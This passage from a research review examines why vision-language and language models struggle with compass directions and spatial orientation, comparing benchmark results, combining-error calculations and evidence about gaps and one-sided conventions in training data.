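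When given answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest compass score, 50%, in its reasoning mode, but scored 30% in its ordinary mode. GPT-5-mini and two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 48%, while GPT-4o mini scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The table shows five commercial models' compass scores in both formats and their scores on all the orientation questions, which also cover rotation, facing, stacking and whether a tool suits the left or right hand.

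| Model | Compass, four options | All orientation, four options | Compass, open answer | All orientation, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 60.4 | 34 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44 | 54.0 | 40 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44 | 46.5 | 26 | 24.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38 | 47.5 | 30 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 48.0 | 34 | 31.7 |

When given answer options, all five models did worse on the compass questions than on orientation as a whole, but with open-ended answers, four of them did better on the compass questions. The results on these photographs therefore don't consistently show that compass terms add difficulty of their own. The test is also too small to settle the matter. The compass scores rise in steps of two points, which implies 50 questions and a margin of error of about 14 points either way on each score.

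Scores on the open answers are also less certain because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked them. On a sample of orientation answers, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 81% of the time, so it may have misjudged about one answer in five. People scored 91.6% on the whole orientation group when given answer options and 70.3% without them.

A map usually marks north with an arrow or a compass rose, which the reader has to find and apply, whereas the questions in the compass benchmark state the reference direction in words. *FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about real maps from government and other public reports in 32 countries, and 137 of the questions require the compass. Models write free answers, and when the answer is a direction, the scoring allows some tolerance among the eight compass points.

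Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 11 models, with 38.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 37.2%. The human participants, doctoral researchers who mostly had map expertise, scored 84.9%. Pyo and colleagues kept a question only if at least two-thirds of the people who checked it agreed with the official answer, which put a lower limit on the human score.

These totals are a poor measure of compass skill because they also cover distance and four relations between areas, such as whether two regions share a border. About 60% of the questions also require two or more maps. Pyo and colleagues list misread legends among the common errors, along with failures to line up maps because their scales or styles differed. A model can therefore get a compass question wrong for reasons other than misreading the north arrow.

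### Which gaps have closed

Scores from different direction tests are hard to compare because guessing gets 50% on some and 19% on others. One way to put them on the same scale is to calculate how much of the gap between guessing and the human score the best model closes. The table does this with the published accuracies, in percent.

| Question | Test | Guessing | Best model | People | Distance covered |
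|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object in a given part of the picture? | Kong and colleagues | 50 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 98 |
| How far has the photograph turned? | Niu and colleagues | 25 | 70.3 | 98.5 | 62 |
| Compass direction in a photograph | Wasi and colleagues | 25 | 50 | 91.6 (all orientation questions) | 38 |
| Which way do objects face? | Wang and colleagues | 19.0 | 43.7 | 85.0 | 37 |
| What lies where from an object's own side? | Wang and colleagues | 19.4 | 39.4 | 79.9 | 33 |
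| Which way is the sheep heading? | Kong and colleagues | 50 | 56.5 | 100 | 13 |

Vision-language models have essentially solved locating an object within a picture and recognizing an upright photograph, but not judging orientation. The lower rows partly reflect old models, though, since Wang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both tested systems of the GPT-4o generation. DORI shows progress more clearly because Tasnim and colleagues put the same fine-grained questions to several generations of commercial models. They used a random subset of 100 samples per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

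| Model | Object's angle to the picture plane | Direction an object faces | How two objects face relative to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (full test) | 25.5 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.0 | 39.0 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.0 | 33.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 63.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 35.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.5 | 60.0 | 10.5 |
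| GPT-5-Pro | 65.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 16.0 |

The paper's table lists GPT-5-Pro, but what seems to be the same model appears in the text as GPT-5.5-Pro, so its exact version is uncertain. Accuracy on the direction a single object faces rose from 35.5% for GPT-4o to 60% for GPT-5-mini, and Google's models made a similar jump. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current scores may well be higher.

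The last column shows no such progress. All eight models scored between 8% and 17% on the exact relation between two objects' directions, close to random guessing, and the newest Google and OpenAI models did no better than the oldest. In 2024, the compass benchmark found a similar divide between questions about one icon and questions about two.

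## The view that compass questions demand too much abstraction

Yin and colleagues suggest that models score low on relative compass questions partly because geographical directions are abstract concepts beyond the models' abilities, and because questions about two objects also require a model to process several orientation cues at once. They do not test this explanation. The evidence that models have difficulty combining information is much stronger than the evidence that they have difficulty with compass terms.

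It is still reasonable to think that compass terms are hard in themselves. A picture can show an arrow pointing left, but nothing in it looks like north. Each question defines the directions anew, so the same arrow can point west in one question and southeast in another. A model therefore can't learn what west looks like the way it learns what a car looks like. Most maps put north at the top, so a question that puts west there also requires the model to set aside a familiar association.

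Compass questions may be hard for models partly because they require combining several facts. A relative question with icons needs two readings from the image and one label from the text, and a model that replies with just a letter must combine all three without writing out any steps.

### The steps of one question

The question about the aircraft and the flower, in which the nose points south, breaks down into four steps. The benchmark has simpler questions that test each step. The last column gives Gemini 1.5's scores in percent.

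| Step | In the aircraft question | Simpler question | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find both objects | the aircraft and the flower | naming an icon | 98.95 |
| Read the pointer | the nose points up | which way one icon points | 62.64 |
| Relabel the directions | up is south, so right is west, down is north and left is east | which way one icon points, in compass terms | 52.99 (includes reading the pointer) |
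| Look up the target | the flower is at the upper left, which is southeast | where one icon lies from another | 64.80 |

To do the relabelling, a model can either work out new names for all eight directions, as in a sample answer that Yin and colleagues wrote for training, or use a single offset, which here is four places round the compass. The offset is less to remember, but unless it is zero or four places, the model must also count in the right direction. The model must then keep the new names or the offset until it has found the flower.

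### Do separate errors add up to the whole drop?

If models fail only because each extra step adds a chance of error, their scores on the simpler questions should predict their scores on the full question. Yin and colleagues did not check this. The calculation here is this report's own and uses only their published scores.

Suppose that Gemini's errors at each step are independent. It reads the pointer correctly 62.6% of the time and locates the target 64.8% of the time. Its single-icon scores also suggest that it relabels correctly about 85% of the time (0.530/0.626). The predicted score is then

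0.626 × 0.648 × (0.530 / 0.626) ≈ 34%.

Gemini scored 17.04%, half of that. Since 0.626 cancels, the prediction is the compass score for one icon multiplied by the image score for two icons.

This simple product leaves out correct answers that come from errors that cancel. For example, a model that misreads both the pointer and the target by one place clockwise still gets the right answer. One way to allow for this is to assume that a model with a score of *p* works out the answer with probability *k* and otherwise picks one of the eight directions at random. Then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, so *k* = (8*p* − 1)/7. The model works out the full question only when it works out both parts, and otherwise it guesses. The table shows both predictions in percent.

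| Model | Simple product | Allowing for lucky errors | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 17.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 26.9 | 18.65 |
| LLaVA-13B | 6.3 | 14.3 | 13.41 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 11.90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.1 | 13.6 | 20.26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.46 |

Gemini falls about 20 points short of the better estimate and GPT-4o mini about 8. The LLaVA models match it, but they were so close to guessing on the simpler questions that their scores could hardly drop further. The Claude models beat it by more than six points. However, their scores for locating one icon from another were near chance, and they may have misunderstood that question, in which case those scores don't measure the step. The evidence for an extra loss therefore comes from two of the six models.

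Errors on the two steps may not be independent. A cluttered picture, for example, might make both readings harder. The errors would then tend to fall on the same questions, which would leave more questions fully correct and raise the predicted score. Errors that overlapped less than chance would predict would lower it, but only to a limit. Gemini failed 47.0% of the single-icon compass questions and 35.2% of the two-icon image questions. If those failures never overlapped, they would spoil 82.2% of the full questions and leave 17.8% correct. Gemini's actual score is slightly below that. So unless its errors almost never overlapped, at least one step must have become harder when the question combined them.

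The calculation does not account for how each test fixes the compass. The single-icon test uses the top of the picture, while the relative test uses the pointer, which can face any way. Relabelling from a tilted pointer is probably harder than one would infer from the 85%. This cannot fully explain the shortfall, though, because Gemini's score also fell sharply on the letter questions, which have no pointer.

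The claim about combining cues predicts an extra loss of this kind. The loss does not prove the claim, because a model that ignored the stated reference direction whenever a second object appeared would show a similar loss.

### Compass questions without pictures

Tests in plain text show how well models handle the compass when there is nothing to see. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested 28 language models on 5,760 questions with eight possible answers each. A program generated the questions from six templates, which Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, print in full. They can be paraphrased as follows:

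| Template | Situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking south along the east shore of a lake. Where is the lake? | west |
| 2 | The same, but the walker then turns back | west |
| 3 | Walking south along the east side of a park. Where is the bandstand at its center? | west |
| 4 | Walking east along the south side of an east–west road. Where is the road? | north |
| 5 | Walking south along the east shore of an island. Where is the sea? | east |
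| 6 | The same, but the walker then turns back | east |

The program varied the directions, the grammatical person ("I am", "she is") and the means of travel, from walking to unicycling. The turn in templates 2 and 6 changes which way the traveler faces but not where the water is. A model also has to distinguish a lake, which lies inside its shore, from the sea, which lies outside an island's shore.

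Like relative compass questions, these questions require combining a given direction with a spatial layout. Here, however, both are in words, and north keeps its usual meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before replying.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | reasoning | 92 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | ordinary | about 83 (calculated from its results by template) |
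| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ordinary; best in the 2024 version of the study | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | ordinary; best of those run on a laptop | 41 |
| OLMo 2 | ordinary; lowest of the 28 | 16 |
| Random guessing | | 12.5 |

Reasoning models took the top four places. Cohn and Blackwell told every model to reply with only the answer, an instruction they would not give again because it may stop ordinary models from working through the problem. Ordinary models therefore faced the same constraint as a model that answers the compass benchmark with a single letter.

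The 60% score in 2024 supports the idea that compass reasoning was hard for models of that period, even without pictures. But that score is about three times the best relative compass score in Yin and colleagues' test, which suggests that the pictures or the unusual position of north made the questions much harder. The comparison is loose because the questions and models differ.

Much of the remaining error in the best models comes from one template, the road question. It was the hardest for every model, and o1 got only 55% of these questions right, which implies about 99% accuracy on the other five templates. GPT-4.5 missed every road question and answered everything else correctly. Its wrong answers were usually 90 degrees off, in line with the road. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that GPT-4.5's developer had trained it on their questions. They also acknowledge that the wording could be read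 as asking which way the road runs, so errors on this template may reflect the question more than the models' compass reasoning.

Two other patterns fit the abstraction claim better. All but one of the models were less accurate on northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest than on the four main directions. Cohn and Blackwell think the two-word names may confuse language models, and o1 also used more reasoning on these answers, as if each took two steps. Half of the compass benchmark's answers are two-word directions, but Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy by direction. Accuracy also changed with the person and the means of travel, such as a unicycle, though neither affects the answer and a model that had abstracted the rule would do equally well regardless of them.

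Very small models use cruder shortcuts. Andreakis and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters, and it scored 4.38%, far below chance. Of its wrong answers, 71.62% repeated a direction from the question, usually the first one mentioned. That direction is the walker's heading, which is always at right angles to the correct answer, so copying it is always wrong. In the compass benchmark, the target lies in the reference direction about one time in eight, so copying the stated label would score about the same as random guessing.

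Newer models answer most text questions about compass directions correctly. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) includes 99 questions about directions between points, such as what the opposite of a direction is, or what follows when *x* is north of *y* and *y* is north of *z*. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 correctly, and 30 of the 33 model configurations got every question about opposites right. GPT-4o, a larger model than the GPT-4o mini that Yin and colleagues tested, gave the wrong answer to the question that combines north with north. The age of the models therefore matters, and the best ones can now handle the concept of a compass direction.

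### Keeping track of several facts

A model may have learned every rule a question requires and still lose an intermediate result. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested this with grids described only in text. In one task, the model converts a list of grid positions into walking directions. "Forward" always means up the grid in the fixed version, but means the direction the walker currently faces in the moving version. The instruction "right 2, forward 1" leads from (0, 0) to (2, 1) in the fixed version. In the moving version, the walker turns right, takes two steps, and then takes one more in the same direction, ending at (3, 0).

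GPT-4o got 89% of these conversions right in the fixed version and 67% in the moving version. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, fell from 100% to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% in both. In their written reasoning, the larger models that failed worked out the new heading after a turn, but did not use it in the next step and continued as though the directions were fixed.

GPT-4o scored 93% when translating north, south, east and west into left, right, forward and backward, better than when it started from grid positions, so compass words were not the obstacle here. Sidhu and Hockenmaier describe this as a simpler version of the moving task, and the compass terms may have helped because the model did not have to work out the direction of each move.

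*DecompSR* (2025) also found that accuracy fell substantially as models had to combine more directions between objects to answer a question. The models handled changes of wording and names reasonably well. The benchmark's more than five million generated questions are text without images, so poor vision cannot be the cause of the drop.

The same decline occurs with pictures. *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,500 four-option questions about photographs, each with one, two or three conditions to satisfy. A question with three conditions might ask for the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person. The table shows the average accuracy of 37 models in percent.

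| Viewpoint | One condition | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 66.2 | 42.1 |
| Someone in the scene | 31.9 | 17.7 |

The researchers conclude that a change of viewpoint and extra conditions each make the other harder to handle. The upper row is solid evidence that conditions add difficulty, but the lower row is harder to interpret. Guessing would score 25%, and in the lower row the models began barely above that and ended below it, which leaves little room to measure an interaction. A score below chance suggests that the models chose particular wrong answers more often, perhaps the objects that fit the camera's view.

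Lee, Jang and colleagues describe a question on which three models mentioned the condition "in front of" in their explanations but then ignored it and chose the farthest rectangular object. This single example was picked to illustrate a failure, but it matches the text-grid results in which models forgot the heading. Wasi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from errors on everyday photographs. They found that models handle objects, colors and simple relations well but "break down systematically when multiple cues must be integrated".

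### Changing the viewpoint without compass words

If the compass were the main difficulty, models should do much better when a question changes the viewpoint but names no directions. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, a clinical test of spatial memory in which a person studies a landscape and then picks out the same place from four pictures. The computer-generated landscapes have different lighting and weather each time, and the camera may move up to 180 degrees around the scene.

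Frey gave 100 questions, 20 for each camera angle, to 16 models and one person. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 45 |
| All 16 models | 61 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 23 |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognized every place from the original angle but only 35% after a turn of 45 degrees. The models did worst at 135 degrees, where their combined 15% is clearly below chance, and somewhat better at 180 degrees, so difficulty does not simply grow with the angle. Frey suggests that models compare the options with something like a mirror image of the original, which helps them at 180 degrees and misleads them at the angles in between. With 20 questions per angle, individual models' figures are rough, and a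 single person's results can show only that the task is possible.

Better instructions did not help the one model on which Frey tried them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered the 80 questions with a changed viewpoint under six prompt wordings, some of which spelled out a method, such as rotating the peaks mentally, starting from one prominent peak or imagining the scene from above. It got between 11 and 19 answers right (13.8% to 23.8%), depending on the wording, and guessing would give 20. The differences are too small to rank the wordings.

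Frey's most informative change was to make the wrong options less similar to the right one. In the main test, the closest wrong landscape differed from the right one by about 7 meters in the arrangement of its features. When Frey raised this to about 31 meters, accuracy on the changed viewpoints rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models did not improve significantly. Gemini can therefore transform a view when it needs only an approximate layout, so a general inability to change viewpoint does not explain its errors. Frey concludes that Gemini's internal map is too coarse.

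It is unclear whether a coarse map would affect the compass benchmark, where neighboring directions are 45 degrees apart. If it did, many answers should be off by one direction, such as south instead of southeast. The published scores can't show whether this happens.

### The same content as text and as a picture

The abstraction explanation assumes that models see the picture well enough but fail at the reasoning that follows. Giving a model the same problem as text and as an image tests that assumption, because both forms require the same reasoning. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's o4-mini on SPaRC, a set of spatial planning puzzles. The model solved 15.8% of them as text and 5.6% as images. The low text score shows that the reasoning alone is hard for the model, and the lower image score shows that the picture adds further difficulty.

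*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) showed three models from different families images of the same grids, drawn with either text characters or filled squares. The models' F1 scores, which penalize both missed cells and false ones, were 29% to 39% with filled squares, 34 to 54 points lower than with text characters. Both versions had the same layout, so they required the same abstraction. The paper proposes that the models locate things mainly by reading them as text and are much weaker at locating shapes that are not characters.

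The compass benchmark partly tests whether models depend on reading text, because it uses letters, numbers and icons. Models that depend on text should locate letters and numbers better than icons. Both Claude models did, but GPT-4o mini, Gemini and the two LLaVA models located icons better than letters or numbers. Icons may also be easier for other reasons, such as their size or the wording of the question, but dependence on text cannot be the general reason why these models get directions wrong.

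## The view that training data leave gaps

Another explanation for the low compass scores is that the models saw too few suitable examples in training. Yin and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and did not examine any training data.

People who blame the data often treat two claims as one. The first is that examples are scarce, because captions seldom state where things are. A model is therefore trained on few pictures described with "left of" and fewer still with "west of". The second is that the examples are one-sided, since nearly all follow one convention, with north at the top of the map and the axes of a graph in their usual positions. More data of the same kind should help if the problem is scarcity, but could reinforce the errors if the problem is one-sidedness. One-sided examples should also lead a model to give answers that would be right under the usual convention.

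### Spatial words in web captions

The best-known evidence that spatial phrases are scarce in training data comes from Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* They counted 12 spatial phrases in the English captions of LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They also filtered out non-spatial uses such as "under $25", which removed 96% of the captions with "under". The last column below converts some of their percentages into the expected number of captions in a batch of 32,768, the size CLIP's developers used.

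| Phrase | Share of captions (%) | Expected captions per batch |
|---|---|---|
| in front of | 0.0862 | 28 |
| behind | 0.0489 | 16 |
| above | 0.0422 | 14 |
| under | 0.0097 | 3 |
| on the left | 0.0038 | 1 |
| to the left of | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| All 12 phrases | 0.2191 | 72 |

"To the left of" would appear about once in six batches. Kamath and colleagues suggest that people leave such phrases out because the position may be obvious (a house is above the water) or unimportant to someone summing up a whole picture ("a cluttered kitchen"), and because "next to" is more casual than "to the left of".

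The spatial phrases that do appear are often hard to learn from. "Left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture, and web captions follow no single convention. *What's left can't be right* (2023) points out that the only way to tell whether a caption in a large dataset reverses left and right is to check the picture by hand. Many phrases, such as "a house above water", are also predictable without the picture, so a model can learn the wording and ignore the layout.

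Kamath and colleagues ran a small test of whether frequency matters, using the word "background". It appears in 0.84% of the captions, about four times as often as all 12 phrases combined. They showed two OpenCLIP models photographs of one object behind another. The models chose correctly 52% of the time when the captions used "behind", barely above chance, and 67% of the time when they used "in the background". This suggests that the models had learned something about depth but linked it to the more common word. The researchers found no other frequent word to repeat the test with, so the result rests on one word.

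### Matched photographs, then and now

Kamath and colleagues tested models on spatial relations alone, using 820 photographs they took of household objects in 205 sets of four. Only the position changes within a set, so a mug might appear on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. Most pictures of dogs and tables show the dog under the table, so one set includes a dog on a table to keep models from guessing the usual position. The model must choose among four captions that differ only in the spatial phrase.

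Of the 18 models, 12 scored below 35%, and the best scored 47.8%. Guessing would score 25%, and people scored 100% on a sample. No model got all four pictures right in more than 2.9% of the sets, and some models gave the same one or two phrases for every picture. When the researchers instead edited objects to be red, yellow, green or blue, the four CLIP-type models they tested matched every picture with the right color. This contrast fits the scarcity claim, but how often captions mention them is not the only difference between colors and positions, since "left of" requires comparing two objects and a color belongs to one.

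These results are now out of date. *SpaRE* (Ogezi and Shi, 2025) reports scores for newer models on the same photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two halves of the test, one with furniture and one with objects on a black tabletop.

| Model | Furniture | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 44.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 90.0 |
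| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Whatever the web captions lacked, the developers of these models found enough data, or trained on it well enough, to teach the basic relations. GPT-4o mini, which Yin and colleagues also tested, identified objects' positions correctly in most of these photographs. On the compass benchmark, it correctly answered fewer than half of the image-direction questions about two objects, and it scored close to chance when the questions used compass terms. Some of the difference arises because the benchmark has eight options, including diagonals. But too few examples of "left of" can't be the main reason for a compass score that low.

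### Adding the missing examples

Adding spatial examples should help if scarcity is the cause, but it helped only slightly when Kamath and colleagues tried it. They trained CLIP further on four million LAION captions that contain spatial phrases, and its score on the matched photographs rose from 31.0% to 33.1%. They then added a false copy of each caption with the opposite phrase, so that the model had to read the relation to succeed. The model narrowed its choice to the true caption and the false copy but could not learn to choose between them.

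The researchers argue that contrastive training rarely requires a model to use spatial phrases. Unless another caption in the batch describes the same objects in a different arrangement, the model can find the right match from the objects alone. This explains the first failure but not the one with false captions. They suspect that such a model needs a different design or more detailed supervision, such as boxes drawn round the objects. Ambiguous captions may also have contributed, because a model can't learn to tell "left" from "right" if the labels are unreliable.

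Ogezi and Shi had much more success with a different kind of data. They used a language model to turn long, detailed descriptions of 455,000 real pictures into 3.4 million spatial questions and answers, then trained Qwen2-VL on them. The 2B version rose from 44.6% to 93.4% on the furniture photographs. Here the model has to write the spatial word as its answer, so it can't succeed by recognizing the objects alone. This is good evidence that a shortage of suitable training examples held the small model back on simple relations.

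The gains were much smaller on 3DSRBench, a harder test of three-dimensional relations. The 7B version improved from 49.2% to 57.5%, while people score 95.7%. Ogezi and Shi found that the models still failed to take another person's viewpoint. They trace this to the original descriptions, which people wrote from the camera's position, so the questions generated from them had the same bias.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found limits to adding data, and conclude in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* that more data alone is not enough. One of their tasks shows two views of a simulated room. The model must imagine standing where the first was taken, facing a named object, and say in which direction an object visible only in the second view lies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.25% before training, and guessing would score 25%. When the researchers trained it on 1,000 to 10,000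 examples, its improvement leveled off quickly, at a lower score than on a task that requires only matching objects between views. However, people averaged only 51.25% on the direction task, so the model's low score after training may partly reflect difficult or unclear questions.

### A controlled test with artificial scenes

Researchers cannot easily change two billion captions and retrain a large model to see the effect. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, instead built a miniature training setup in which they controlled every example. Each image is a row of ten pixels. An object is one pixel with a number that identifies its kind, and the caption for two objects reads, for example, "17 is on the left of 19". They trained small image and text encoders from scratch with CLIP's contrastive method.

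They withheld some arrangements from training and tested three kinds of generalization:

- recognizing a single object in a position where the model had never seen it
- describing a familiar pair of objects in new positions
- describing a pair of objects that the model had seen only one at a time

For each picture, the right caption had to score higher than every other caption in the study, including ones about single objects. The researchers varied how many kinds of object appeared in the training pairs and how many layouts they showed for each pair. Adding more kinds of object improved all three types of generalization and led to high accuracy, while adding more layouts made little difference.

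That result refines the scarcity claim by suggesting that the variety of things described in spatial captions matters more than the number of captions. A million captions about dogs under tables may teach a model about dogs and tables, but to learn "under" as a relation that applies to anything, it needs examples of the word used with many different objects.

The researchers also worked out how the successful models tell left from right. They simplified the image encoder to one layer with four attention heads, components that each set how much weight every pixel gets when the encoder summarizes the picture. One head gave most weight to the object on the right, whatever it was, and the others tended to give more weight to the left. This bias came from an interaction between the codes for position and the codes for content, which added a weight that changed steadily along the row. When the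 researchers set that contribution to zero, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%. The model could still identify the two objects but not which was on the left. Models that failed to generalize lacked this steady change in weight.

The same mechanism appeared in two-dimensional pictures of four by four pixels, where the model described 98% of new pairs correctly. When training included captions in both directions, such as "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17", the one-layer model failed to rank both true captions at the top. It succeeded after the researchers gave the text encoder a second layer, so good data alone was not enough.

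Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment shows that contrastive training can teach left and right, which Kamath and colleagues' failed attempts had put in doubt. But its conditions were unusually favorable. Every two-object caption states the relation correctly from the same viewpoint. In a typical run, the pairs draw on 15 kinds of object, and by a rough calculation a batch of 50 has about a one-in-five chance of containing the reversed caption for a given picture. A batch of web captions would almost never contain one. The experiment varied the diversity of the examples but not how rare or unreliable they were, so it doesn't show how much spatial language a real model needs. It also leaves open whether large models trained on natural pictures use the same mechanism.

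### Examples that follow one convention

The evidence that training data are one-sided comes mostly from patterns in models' errors. Sidhu and Hockenmaier also ran their text-only grid task in reverse, giving models instructions such as "right 2, forward 1" and asking where they ended up. They call the version with fixed directions "cardinal", although it uses no compass words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which small models gave the right final position on a flat grid.

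| Model | Fixed directions | Directions turn with the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 30 |
| Llama-8B | 99 | 33 |
| Llama-11B (with vision) | 100 | 32 |
| Qwen-7B | 89 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 29 |

The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so these models could add and subtract positions. Their wrong answers again often matched the correct answers for the fixed version. For example, GPT-4o was facing the left edge of the grid and had to turn right, which should have left it facing up. It concluded that it was facing the right edge, as if "right" always meant the right side of the grid.

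A second task gives a clearer measure. The prompt places a viewer on the grid, states which way the viewer is facing and which axis is on the viewer's right, and asks where a block is. Sidhu and Hockenmaier scored the overlap between the model's direction words and the correct ones. Qwen-7B scored 77 when the viewer faced up the grid, as in a textbook graph, but 52 facing right, 44 facing left and 38 facing down. With the viewer facing down, a model sometimes correctly repeated that smaller *x* values were on the viewer's right, then placed a block with a smaller *x* value on the left. The worked example in the prompt also has the viewer facing down, so these errors didn't come simply from copying the example's orientation.

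This resembles what happens when a model is told that the top of a picture is west but answers as if it were north. Sidhu and Hockenmaier "suspect" that the errors occur partly because models learned the standard axes in pretraining. They think the other cause is the difficulty of updating a frame after each turn. They did not examine any pretraining data, and their results can't fully separate the two causes.

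Their test with compass words also points to the second cause. The model starts facing north and must convert "west 2, north 3, east 1" into "left 2, right 3, right 1". The task uses no coordinates, so a habit of drawing the *y* axis upward shouldn't matter much. GPT-4o did well, but Llama-8B got 9% right and Qwen-72B 53%. After training on 3,000 examples with written reasoning, Llama-8B reached 99%. The improvement is consistent with a gap in training data, but it doesn't show whether the model had lacked practice at turning or had to unlearn a fixed frame of reference.

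Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) put more weight on model design in their survey, *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They argue that current models have no explicit mechanism for managing reference frames and rely on general-purpose attention, so they drift when the viewpoint changes. On this view, more varied data would only partly solve the problem.

Training images can also favor some orientations over others. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye-test charts with the letter E turned in four directions. Accuracy was high when the E faced right, and wrong answers clustered on one direction. For most models that direction was "right", but Claude tended to answer "down". The study links the errors partly to the many vertical and horizontal lines in natural images. That can't explain a preference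 for one direction, because the E has only vertical and horizontal strokes in all four. A likelier cause is that a printed E almost always faces right, though this doesn't explain Claude's answers.

### What researchers have counted

An obvious objection to both claims is that people usually infer the gap from the failure, assuming that if a model does badly on a task, its training data lacked that task. The same reasoning can explain almost any result. Cohn and Blackwell found that o1 answered text questions about compass directions best when the traveler was hiking. They had expected walking to be more common in the training data, so they suggested that hiking may appear more often alongside compass directions, for instance in trail guides. That may be true, but they didn't count how often it does. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the grid navigation tasks, Sidhu and Hockenmaier inferred that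 it must at least have seen similar problems.

Researchers' measurements of the training data depend heavily on what they count. In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee et al. (2024) found about 6 spatial phrases per 100 captions for LAION pictures, while Kamath and colleagues' figure was 0.22%. Chatterjee et al.'s 11 terms include "small", "large", "close" and "far". *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) reports that "left" appears 5.6 million times in LAION-2B, more than fifty times the number implied by Kamath and colleagues' figures for "on the left" and "to the left of".

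Counts for COCO, a smaller collection with captions written by paid workers, also differ. *What's left can't be right* found "left" or "right" in about 0.2% of captions, while *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found left-right keywords in 2.9%, probably because it used a longer list. All these studies found that explicit left-right language is uncommon, but a figure such as "0.2% of captions" is hard to interpret without knowing which words were counted.

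*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) warns that word counts measure how often captions mention a concept, not how often people describe it when it is visible. Almost every photograph with two objects shows a spatial relation, but captions rarely describe it.

For image generators trained on LAION, the 2024 count compared six pairs of opposites, such as "above" and "below". In five pairs, the generators favored the relation that was more common in the captions. "Above", for example, appears about 2.5 times as often as "below". "Left" and "right" had similar counts, and the generators' preference between them was very small. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the one-sidedness claim, but it concerns drawing pictures, not reading them.

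*Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs* (2024) found a less direct link between word frequency in the training data and LLaVA's answers. "Right" appears in 6.25% of 80,000 LLaVA training conversations and "left" in only 2.02%, yet LLaVA tended to answer "left". The study suggests that "left" is more reliably spatial because "right" often has other meanings, as in "right of way". That is plausible, but it shows how easily one can adjust an explanation based on training data to fit an unexpected result.

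Fewer counts are available for orientation. Ogezi and Shi found that the most common 17% of spatial relations make up over 90% of the examples in widely used datasets. "On", "left" and "under" dominate, while "facing", which questions about a single object's direction depend on, is rare. The clearest measurement of one-sidedness comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that most objects in two photo collections face one predominant direction.

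No one appears to have counted how often captions use compass words to describe directions within a picture. The word lists that Kamath et al. and Chatterjee et al. used do not include north, south, east or west, and neither does the list in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), a newer count of LAION captions. Searching for the four words would mostly find names such as North Carolina. A model cannot learn where north lies in a picture from a caption like "the north side of the church" unless something in the picture shows it. The useful examples are maps, plans and diagrams whose text gives compass directions between visible things.

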